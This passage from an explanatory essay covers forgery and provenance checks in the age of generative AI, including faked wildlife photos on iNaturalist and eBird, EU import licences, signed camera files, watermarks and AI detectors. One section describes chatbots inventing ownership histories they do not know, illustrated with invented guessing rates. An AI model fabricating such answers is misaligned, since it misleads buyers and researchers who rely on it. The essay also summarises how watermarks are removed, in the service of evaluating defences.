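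*Assistive AI and Data Manipulation in Citizen Science*, a paper by the economist Xinming Du, tries to estimate AI's effect on wildlife records. Users discuss it in the forum thread *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*. Du found that records of rare species in unlikely parts of Brazil increased by about 22% after AI tools spread, while eBird's filters sent a smaller share of them to expert reviewers. The harpy eagle, which needs continuous rainforest, had no eBird records from 2017 to 2020 in municipalities with less than 5% forest cover, but records later appeared in several with less than 2%.

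New combinations of a rare species and a poorly forested municipality rose from 1,047 in the four years to 2020 to 1,574 in the next five. Per year, that is an increase from about 262 to 315, or 20% between the two periods. (The paper, as quoted on the forum, calls this an annual increase, which would mean much faster growth.)

The figures may be right, but the link to AI is weak. A forum user who reviews eBird records in Brazil offered a simpler explanation. Visiting birders often start a checklist at their hotel and leave it running all day while they drive to distant forests, so eBird places the forest birds in the town. The harpy eagles in deforested municipalities may have been real birds recorded in the wrong place. Another user noted that most eBird records need no photo, so few people would bother to fake one. Du's argument would be stronger if the paper had counted how many of the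 unlikely records had photos and how many of those showed signs of AI.

### What gave the fakes away

| Case | What gave it away | Would better software remove the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for paintings | Same description used for different works | Yes, and careful use of existing software would too |
| Mantis from Malaysia | Head, antennae and pattern unknown to a specialist | Probably, if the user asks for a known species |
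| Scottish willow tit | Deformed feet and beak | Yes |
| Brazilian blackbird | Probably the location | No, but a change to another local species wouldn't have this sign |
| Retouched sparrow | Comparison with the original photo | No, as long as somebody has the original |

The entry for the blackbird is an inference, because Ryan says only that somebody detected it. The last column is a judgement, though some evidence already supports it. In the Gemini thread, a user gave the model two of their own photos, a sharp one of a moth and a slightly blurred one of a jumping spider, and asked for a new image based on each. Gemini copied the blur and the sensor noise as well as the animal. Another user replied that this had ruined their rule that a picture could be "too good to be genuine".

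The new images weren't exact copies, so a reverse image search wouldn't find the originals. Singapore Birds (2025), a birding website, had already explained that such searches fail on newly generated pictures. It also warned that people could add a fake bird to a real photo of other birds, and the background would then pass any check.

Anatomical mistakes will probably last longest in obscure groups. In the same thread, a user tested an AI-made picture of a non-biting midge and found errors in the number of antennal segments, the wing veins and the male genitalia. The user, who had spent two years learning the group, thought most people wouldn't notice. These groups also have the fewest specialists who can find the mistakes, and Ryan notes that taxonomy already has too few experts.

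A whole record is harder to invent than a picture. A user in the forum thread about Anderson's article pointed out that the season, the habitat, anything visible in the background, and the other places the same person claims to have been that week all have to agree. When one record looks wrong, experienced users check the rest of the account, which would have caught Gupta earlier. But a chatbot can look up when a species flies and where it lives, just as it can look up when a country introduced postcodes. The account's history is better evidence than these details because a forger needs time and consistency to build one.

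Each fake record also does less damage when the forger chooses a plausible place. Lees told *The Guardian* that "nobody is falling for a toucan sighting in Siberia", and one more common bird in its usual range hardly changes a map. But many such records could make a declining species look stable.

Independent checks are still useful, but they help less with birds than with rocks. Geologists could return to Gupta's localities years later and look for conodonts. A real rare bird at a feeder will often have several witnesses because it attracts other birdwatchers, but it may also leave before they arrive, so finding no bird the next morning is weak evidence of a fake.

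Researchers can detect a fraud by examining a physical specimen long after everyone involved has died. Ryan gives the example of the Charlton brimstone, a yellow butterfly with a blue moon on each wing. The London chemist James Petiver described it in the early 1700s, and Linnaeus afterwards included it in a book on rare insects. The Danish insect specialist Johann Christian Fabricius later examined the specimen in the British Museum and found that somebody had painted the moons on a common brimstone. If only a photograph had been kept, Fabricius would have had no specimen to examine and the error would have remained.

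### What the platforms have done

Lees and colleagues want platforms to authenticate images and check metadata. They also want AI detection software, according to Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research*. They put much of their emphasis on education, citing "a pressing need to educate contributors" about what image manipulation does to the scientific record. This makes sense if most false images come from people who only wanted a nicer photo. Such people will usually stop once they know about the harm, and they often still have the original.

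iNaturalist now treats generated and altered images differently. Under iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image*, any user can flag a photo or sound as artificially generated. A notice then replaces the file, and the record drops to "casual" grade. For a real photo that somebody has edited too heavily, iNaturalist asks users to vote that the evidence doesn't accurately depict the organism or scene, and to encourage the observer to upload an accurate file. Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* reports that flagged records stay out of the datasets iNaturalist shares with the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that scientists worldwide use.

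iNaturalist asks users to assume that others mean well. A forum contributor who wrote as a member of staff explained that many people post somebody else's photo because they failed to get their own and want to show what they think they saw. A generated image can serve the same purpose. The site's design encourages this a little, because a record needs a photo or a sound recording to reach research grade. Students with a quota of observations to fill have a stronger motive, as do participants in events that reward the longest lists.

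eBird and the Macaulay Library apply two labels:

- "Over-edited" is for real recordings with too much sharpening, noise reduction or upscaling. They stay public, but the label warns researchers.
- "Artificial" is for media that AI has generated or changed beyond reliability. Only the contributor and Cornell staff can still see them.

eBird treats a rarity record supported by an AI-made image as a falsified record, and it may go as far as hiding all of a person's records for repeated or deliberate violations. It asks contributors who missed the photo to submit a written description or a sketch made at the time. A sketch is weaker evidence than a real photo, but nobody will mistake it for one. It also prefers a blurry original to a sharper version that software has filled in. Museums and insurers could adopt the same rule for old family snapshots.

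The policy protects Merlin as well as the individual records. Cornell uses the archive to train Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sounds. If the archive accepted enough false blackbird records, Merlin could learn to recognise other fakes as genuine, much as accepted scroll forgeries made later forgeries look genuine.

### AI as a provenance researcher

The software that writes false certificates can also help check them, since it can easily find identical descriptions. A computer can quickly compare all 780 pairs among forty certificates, which would be tedious for a person. An adjuster sees only the certificates in one claim, but a program could compare those in every claim an insurer has received, including claims from people who had supposedly never met. ArtDependence reports that insurers and appraisers are already trying out AI to find signs of manipulation in metadata.

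The Center for Art Law, a nonprofit in New York, lists AI tools for tracing stolen heritage, including SWOADS, which the Italian police use to compare pictures found online with their records of stolen art. Neither SWOADS nor the Art Loss Register can recognise freshly looted objects.

Using AI to compare two pictures or texts is fairly safe because a person can check the result by looking at them. Asking a chatbot who owned a vase in 1930 is much riskier because it may produce an answer even when it lacks the information. The damage depends on how often this happens.

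Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner asks about 100 objects and the model knows the true history of 30. The rest have no known history. The owner's results at four assumed rates of guessing would be:

| Rate of guessing | True histories | Invented histories | Share of answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 50% | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| 20% | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| 10% | 30 | 7 | 81% |

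A model that can search the web might get more than 30 of the histories right. But the owner can't tell the true histories from the invented ones without checking each. Most undocumented antiquities have no recoverable history, so the correct answer is usually that nobody knows. A model that rarely gives that answer is poorly suited to provenance research, even if it gets many histories right.

Searching real archives avoids invented records but can turn up false matches. Suppose one old auction lot in 1,000 is described vaguely enough to fit a particular vase by accident. A researcher who reads 10 lots has a 1% chance of finding a false match, while software has a 63% chance if it reads 1,000 lots and a 99% chance if it reads 5,000. The Greenhalghs needed some luck to find a real sale with a vague Egyptian entry. With the right software, an honest owner could now find a similarly vague entry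 for almost any object, and would have a genuine catalogue page as evidence. Buyers should therefore ask how many records the search covered, and give little weight to a match that depends on a loose description.

Lawyers and authenticators are more hopeful. The Center for Art Law has suggested that AI could be the disinterested third party that helps buyers avoid lawsuits. Its session *AI and Art Authentication* (2025) presented AI as a possible "fourth leg" alongside provenance, expert judgement and scientific tests. Software has an advantage over some experts because it doesn't earn a commission on the sale. But a model trained on published catalogues will repeat their mistakes, and the owner can rephrase a question until the answer is favourable. Buyers should run their own search rather than rely on the seller's printout.

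The Australian Wildlife Conservancy trained software on more than 1.1 million camera-trap images that people had checked. Ryan reports that the software sorts new pictures into groups, and people then verify which species they show. This is a sensible division of labour, and it could also work for a vase's ownership history. Software could suggest auction lots and old photographs, and a person would open the catalogue or write to the archive before anyone added a name.

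## Import licences and signed files: certifying origin in advance

The Metropolitan Museum asked Egypt about a forged export licence when the sale was already under way, and never sent the whole document. Two newer systems record an origin earlier. Since 28 June 2025, the European Union has required importers of many cultural objects to show, before the objects clear customs, that they were exported legally. Some cameras and AI programs now sign each file when they create it, so that viewers can see where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

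### Which objects need a licence

The import rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/880* (2019). Germany's licensing office gives a short overview in the Federal Art Administration's *EU Import Regulation No 2019/880*. There are three levels:

| Level | Objects | Age | Value | What the importer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | Any cultural object that left its country of origin illegally | Any, for most types | Any | Nothing in advance |
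| Import licence | Archaeological finds and pieces of dismembered monuments | Over 250 years | Any | Applies to a national authority and waits |
| Importer statement | Fossils, coins, inscriptions, seals, art, manuscripts and others | Over 200 years | €18,000 or more per item | Signs a declaration online and keeps the papers |

The general ban has applied since December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers on the EU legislation* (2024), customs officers have to act if they come across a suspicious shipment or receive a tip, but the ban doesn't oblige them to check every shipment.

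Every fossil is old enough to need a statement, so the requirement depends only on price. The Archaeoraptor slab, which sold for $80,000, would have needed one, but Gupta's conodonts or a fossil worth €17,000 would not. The statement covers legal export from a country, not the rock layer a fossil came from. It could help Brazil recover a smuggled turtle, but it would not have exposed a real fossil with a false Himalayan locality.

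Objects made or found inside the EU are exempt. *New rules on importing cultural artefacts create headaches at Tefaf Maastricht* (Shaw, 2026) reports on the first major European art fair since the rules took full effect. The London gallery Charles Ede said its Greek and Roman pieces were exempt but its Egyptian ones were not. Another London dealer, Salomon Aaron, expected exhibitors to bring more objects discovered in Europe "just to make life simpler".

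The exemption gives the importer of an undocumented Roman bronze another reason to claim that it came from Europe. If customs officers challenge the claim, the importer may respond with an art historian's appraisal or old ownership papers. If the officers accept this evidence, the bronze needs no licence and nobody examines the rest of its history. Lying is risky because Italy also claims antiquities found in its soil, so a careful seller would invent an old collection as well.

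The line between the second and third levels is also unclear. An Egyptian scarab could count as an archaeological find, which needs a licence at any price, or as an engraved seal, which needs nothing below €18,000. The European Commission says an object that fits both descriptions needs a licence, except that importers of ancient coins may choose between the two. It reasons that ancient mints and workshops made so many coins and seals that some are impossible to trace. The exception is fair to honest collectors, but it leaves most coins outside the system, and looters and forgers both trade heavily in coins.

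### What importers have to show

A licence applicant has to show that the object left its country of origin legally, or that no law restricted its export at the time. If that country issued export certificates, the applicant uploads a copy. If the object left before 24 April 1972, when the UNESCO convention entered into force, or if nobody can reliably determine its country of origin, the applicant may instead show legal export from the last country where the object spent more than five years. The Federal Art Administration says the five-year minimum stops exporters from routing objects through a country with weak laws.

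The exception for unknown origins gives importers a reason not to find out where a piece came from. A dealer whose Roman or Maya piece could have come from several modern countries can also store it for five years, a weakness the exception shares with the museums' old ten-year rule. The authority must still refuse a licence if it has reasonable grounds to believe the export was illegal, but a piece with no history offers little evidence either way.

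An invented case that art dealers put to the European Commission shows how this could work. A man in France inherits a jade medallion from an uncle in Miami. An auction house thinks it is Maya, about 2,000 years old and worth up to €100,000. There are no papers, but friends remember seeing it in the uncle's library in the 1980s. The Commission's answers were:

- A signed appraisal by the auction house's own expert would normally be enough to establish that the medallion came from Mexico.
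- Such an appraisal would also be enough to establish that nobody can tell which country it came from. Officials would then apply US export law instead of Mexican law.
- Sworn statements from the friends could show that it was in Miami by 1980.
- Mexico "could be asked to verify" that the medallion was not on its list of stolen objects.

The auction house earns a commission if the sale goes ahead, and it has a large say in which country's law applies. A list of stolen objects would not include a looted medallion, so Mexico would have to object under its export law.

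The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1079* (2021) lists the other evidence applicants may submit, including customs documents, invoices, insurance and transport papers, condition reports, wills, sworn declarations, appraisals, auction catalogues and photographs. Officials assess this evidence "freely". If the country had no export certificates at the time, officials should ask for as many different types of evidence as possible.

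Generative AI can produce convincing versions of nearly everything on that list. Applicants upload copies, so officials can't examine the paper or ink, the kind of evidence that helped to convict Crowley and Ribnikov. Asking for many types of document helps little if one forger wrote them all. Sworn declarations and signed appraisals are better evidence, since each names someone who takes legal responsibility and whom an official can telephone. The Commission wants appraisers to sign in their own names, not as employees of the auction house.

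### Can officials check foreign papers better than buyers?

Officials are in a stronger position than a private buyer. A foreign ministry is more likely to reply to another government than to a dealer. Officials can demand more documents, inspect the object in person or by video, and refuse the import. Applicants sign a declaration that their statements are true, and member states must set penalties for false ones.

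Officials can also see records from more than one sale. Applications go through a central electronic system called ICG, which the Commission built into its platform for certifying agricultural products. When one country rejects an application, the system notifies all the others, and anyone who reapplies has to mention the earlier rejection. Customs and licensing offices throughout the EU can read decided licences. If a collector like Johannes Behrens, the untraceable German sailor, appeared in the histories of seven objects, officials could find all seven with a search. But the rules don't require such searches, and they catch only forgers who reuse a name.

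But officials may start with no better evidence than the buyer had. They see the same scans, and the regulation doesn't require them to check an export certificate with the country that supposedly issued it. They have 90 days to decide on a complete application, while a ministry in Cairo has no deadline for replying. The law lets them make this check, and the value of that power depends on how often they use it.

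Smugglers can also avoid the system by not applying for a licence. The shipping papers for the Nedjemankh coffin called it a Turkish gypsum box, which would not have prompted anyone to ask for one. Customs officers can compare an object with its licence only if they know it should have one, so catching a false description still depends on luck, a tip or an alert officer.

A licence is hard to forge. The issuing officer signs it electronically, the authority and the system each add a digital seal, and a trusted service time-stamps every main step. A customs officer can look it up directly and confirm in seconds that the authority issued it.

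Misusing a real import licence is easier than forging one. Under the EU regulation, a licence does not count as evidence of lawful provenance or ownership, and the authority can revoke it if the information behind it proves false. Yet the European Commission notes that an importer might apply for a licence that isn't strictly necessary in order to increase "the prestige of the object". Buyers will probably still count a government licence in an object's favour. If the object leaves the EU and comes back, the new licence normally relies on the first one unless officials have new reasons for doubt, so a false history that succeeds once is easier to use again.

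The system is not a permanent provenance archive either, because authorities must erase personal data 20 years after collecting it. Outsiders cannot see the records, but a licence holder can share one with the next owner, so a buyer should ask for that access instead of a printout.

### The first year

The Commission received "only a very limited number" of licence applications in the first six months, according to data its officials presented at a meeting in January (ILAB, the international league of antiquarian booksellers, 2026). Nobody at the meeting could say whether this was because imports had fallen, importers didn't know about the rules, or the paperwork had put them off. Smuggling and false declarations would also keep the number low.

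One of Shaw's sources told her that some dealers had sent stock to the EU before the deadline to cover the first few months. By March 2026 those stocks were running down and the problems were becoming clearer. People in the trade said that customs officers were seizing exempt objects and refusing private collectors the registration number they needed and were entitled to under the rules. One shipper had logged an application for an archaeological object in November and was still waiting.

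The legal time limits allow a decision to take up to 151 days. The authority has 21 days to ask for more information, the applicant has 40 days to supply it, and the authority then has 90 days to decide. The total is consistent with an estimate by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) that the rules could add up to five months to a cross-border sale.

The cost matters most for cheap objects. Charles Ede didn't bring its popular Egyptian amulets to the fair because, as its director Charis Tyndall asked Shaw, "Why would you spend €900 on administration to buy something that's worth a thousand?" That would be less than 1% of the price of a €100,000 sculpture. Laboratory tests are also expensive relative to the price of a cheap object, but they are optional, whereas the law requires an import licence for an archaeological find of any value. Tyndall said the gallery could take its pieces to the fair's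 New York edition instead.

The trade mainly objects that the law is unfair. A critic in Antiques Trade Gazette's *Trade unites against EU import rules* said that it reverses the burden of proof by assuming that an object left its country of origin illegally unless the owner can prove otherwise. The critic also called the law retroactive and proposed exempting anything that had left before 2019. That would have protected many honest owners, but it would also have legalised trade in whatever looters took from Syria and Iraq in the years before the law.

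Missing papers are a problem for honest owners. In an article summarised in Boodle Hatfield's *Has the EU's cultural goods import regime achieved its aim?* (2026), Fred Clark, a partner at the law firm, points out that many works entered private collections when people didn't usually keep such records, so an object with a lawful history could be barred because its paperwork is missing. Surviving papers may not help. *Important update for sellers* (2025), an article for the antiques trade, notes that many old export licences list only something like "100 pictures". Such a licence can't show that it covers a particular picture, and a forger could attach it to any picture of the right age, as the Greenhalghs did with lots in the 1892 sale.

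The European Commission reasonably argues that if nobody can say where an archaeological object has been for the past fifty years, it may well be stolen or looted, and buying it would be imprudent. Officials also have no reason to seize an object just because the application was incomplete. But requiring old papers strengthens the motive to forge them for genuine objects. The Commission has to publish the numbers of licences, rejections and statements by June 2028. The number of rejections for forged papers would be the most useful, but the law doesn't specifically require it.

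### How a camera signs a photograph

Digital signatures like those on the EU's licences can also protect the photographs and scans that people submit as evidence. Content Credentials is the public name for a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It works like this:

1. A camera or program calculates a hash, a short code derived from the whole image. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
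2. It writes a record that can include the device, the time, any edits and whether AI produced the image.
3. It signs the hash and the record with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner. An independent service can add the time.
4. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.
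5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted issuers.

The viewer can learn who signed the file, what the signer recorded about it and whether the file has changed since. The signer is usually a company, such as a camera maker, rather than the photographer. A valid signature from an AI company is good evidence that its software made the picture, because the company has no reason to lie.

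A valid camera signature is weaker evidence about the world than about the file. The camera records whatever is in front of the lens, which may be a screen showing an AI-made picture of a vase. Sony has added depth measurements to help catch this, since a screen is flat. But depth can't distinguish a modern pot from an ancient one, or a forged invoice from a real one. If Woodward had taken signed photographs at Piltdown, they would have shown a real excavation without revealing that the jaw had been planted.

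The device can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III camera after a photographer found that the multiple-exposure function could produce a signed file from an image the camera had not taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation works well against this kind of fault, but it also removes protection from honest photographers who used the same camera.

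### Files without signatures

Signatures are easy to lose because they are normally stored as extra data inside the file. A screenshot doesn't copy that data, and many websites delete it when they compress an upload. *The Washington Post* tested this in October 2025 by posting an AI-made video with Content Credentials on eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial.

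A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery when more genuine files have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of genuine new photographs reach a buyer with an intact camera signature, compared with one fake in 1,000. A signature is then strong evidence that a photograph is genuine, with a likelihood ratio of 100. A missing one has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.9, so the buyer learns almost nothing from it. If 90% of genuine photographs had signatures, the ratio for a missing one would be about 0.1, and the buyer would be right to be suspicious.

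Adoption is therefore important. Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, OpenAI began adding them to its images in 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign the photographs they take. Insurers and wildlife websites could soon benefit, because they mostly deal with new pictures. A birdwatcher with a signed original could also prove that enhancing a copy had changed the bird's appearance.

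Old documents will never benefit in this way. Nobody digitally signed invoices in 1968, so a missing signature on one will always have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence for or against forgery. An owner can photograph the invoice with a phone that signs its images, but the signature only shows that the phone photographed a piece of paper that day. The papers that matter most for antiquities usually date from before 1972, so the new technology can't certify them.

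### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a pattern that an AI generator hides in the picture, sound or text it makes. Google's is called SynthID. Since a watermark is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot or compression that would remove a signature. Only software programmed with the pattern can find it, and a well-designed watermark very rarely turns up in a file by chance.

A watermark is strong evidence that a particular AI tool produced or altered the file, but it doesn't show how much the tool changed. An old family snapshot that somebody sharpened with that tool could carry the same mark as an invented one. The lack of a watermark is weak evidence that a file is genuine, because many generators don't add one and a forger can run an open model without adding one. Researchers have also removed watermarks by adding noise to a picture and having another AI model clean it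 up, which left the picture looking much the same (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*).

An AI detector is software trained on real and artificial examples to estimate which group a new file resembles. It needs no cooperation from the generator's developer, but new generators may not make the mistakes it learned to look for. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Their scores on a standard accuracy measure were 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. These results show that older tests can overstate how well detectors handle newer fakes, but they are a weak guide to current products because both generators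 and detectors have changed since then.

Text detectors can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. A non-native speaker in Cairo or Lima who writes to a London auction house in English about a grandfather's collection could also be wrongly suspected of using AI.

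Detectors raise false alarms just as suspicious adjusters do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer or auction house receives 10,000 files and 5% of them are synthetic. The detector catches 90% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Of the 500 synthetic files, it flags 450 and misses 50.
- Of the 9,500 genuine files, it wrongly flags 475.
- It flags 925 files altogether, and 450 of those flags, or 49%, are right.

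The detector's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, the same as that of ownership papers in the first section's example, where one piece in five was genuine. Here only one file in twenty is synthetic, and the result depends heavily on that share:

| Synthetic share of 10,000 files | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
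| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

No one can yet say which row applies to ownership papers.

The detector is still useful for deciding what to check first. If 5% of files were synthetic and every issuer answered, staff who contacted the issuer of each flagged document would make 925 enquiries instead of 10,000 and find 90% of the fakes. Nobody would lose a claim because of the software alone. Running a second detector would help less than phoning the issuer, because detectors trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes.

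### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators of text, images, sound or video to mark the output as AI-generated or manipulated. Software must be able to read the marks, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. People who use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose it.

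The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. A 2026 amendment gave generators already on the market a short grace period, apparently until 2 December. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The marks should help most with people who don't intend to deceive anyone. A collector who asks a chatbot for a vase's history and passes on the resulting picture or certificate probably won't remove the mark, so a museum could discover where the file came from. The Brazilian photographer whose oriole became a blackbird would be another case, although the exemption for standard editing may leave some enhancement tools unmarked. A deliberate forger can choose a tool without marks, print a marked page and scan it again, or remove the watermark. Text is also much harder to mark than a picture, because someone can retype a letter.

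### Registries and time stamps

A registry avoids some of these problems because it records the object itself before anyone disputes it. According to the European Commission, Interpol's database of stolen art holds descriptions and pictures of more than 50,000 items and is the only international one with certified police information. The EU regulation mentions Object ID, a standard for describing cultural objects that UNESCO recommends. If an owner or museum records an object's measurements, damage and distinguishing marks this way, the police have a record to compare finds against if it is stolen.

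A time stamp makes such a record harder to backdate. The owner calculates the hash of a file, and an independent service signs the hash together with the current time. Anyone can later check that the file existed by that date and has not changed, and the service doesn't need to see the contents. Archives like those Drewe corrupted could photograph each box and time-stamp the photographs, so that nobody could later add a page and backdate a photograph of it. But the time stamps would also cover any papers that forgers had already planted.

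Some companies sell the same service using a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very difficult to alter. This protects an entry from later changes, but Gupta's localities would have been just as false in such a ledger. Buyers also need to know that the entry describes the object on sale, since a seller can offer a good copy with a photograph of the genuine pot. Close-up pictures of cracks and tool marks, or a CT scan, make that substitution much harder.

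A registry entry will become more valuable as it ages, much as the 1970 cutoff made old letters valuable. A family that records its vase now can't prove where it was in 1970, but in 2046 it will be able to prove that its ownership claim is twenty years old. A forger can also register a fake today, so if a registry accepts photographs without examining the objects, fakes registered now will eventually have old records.
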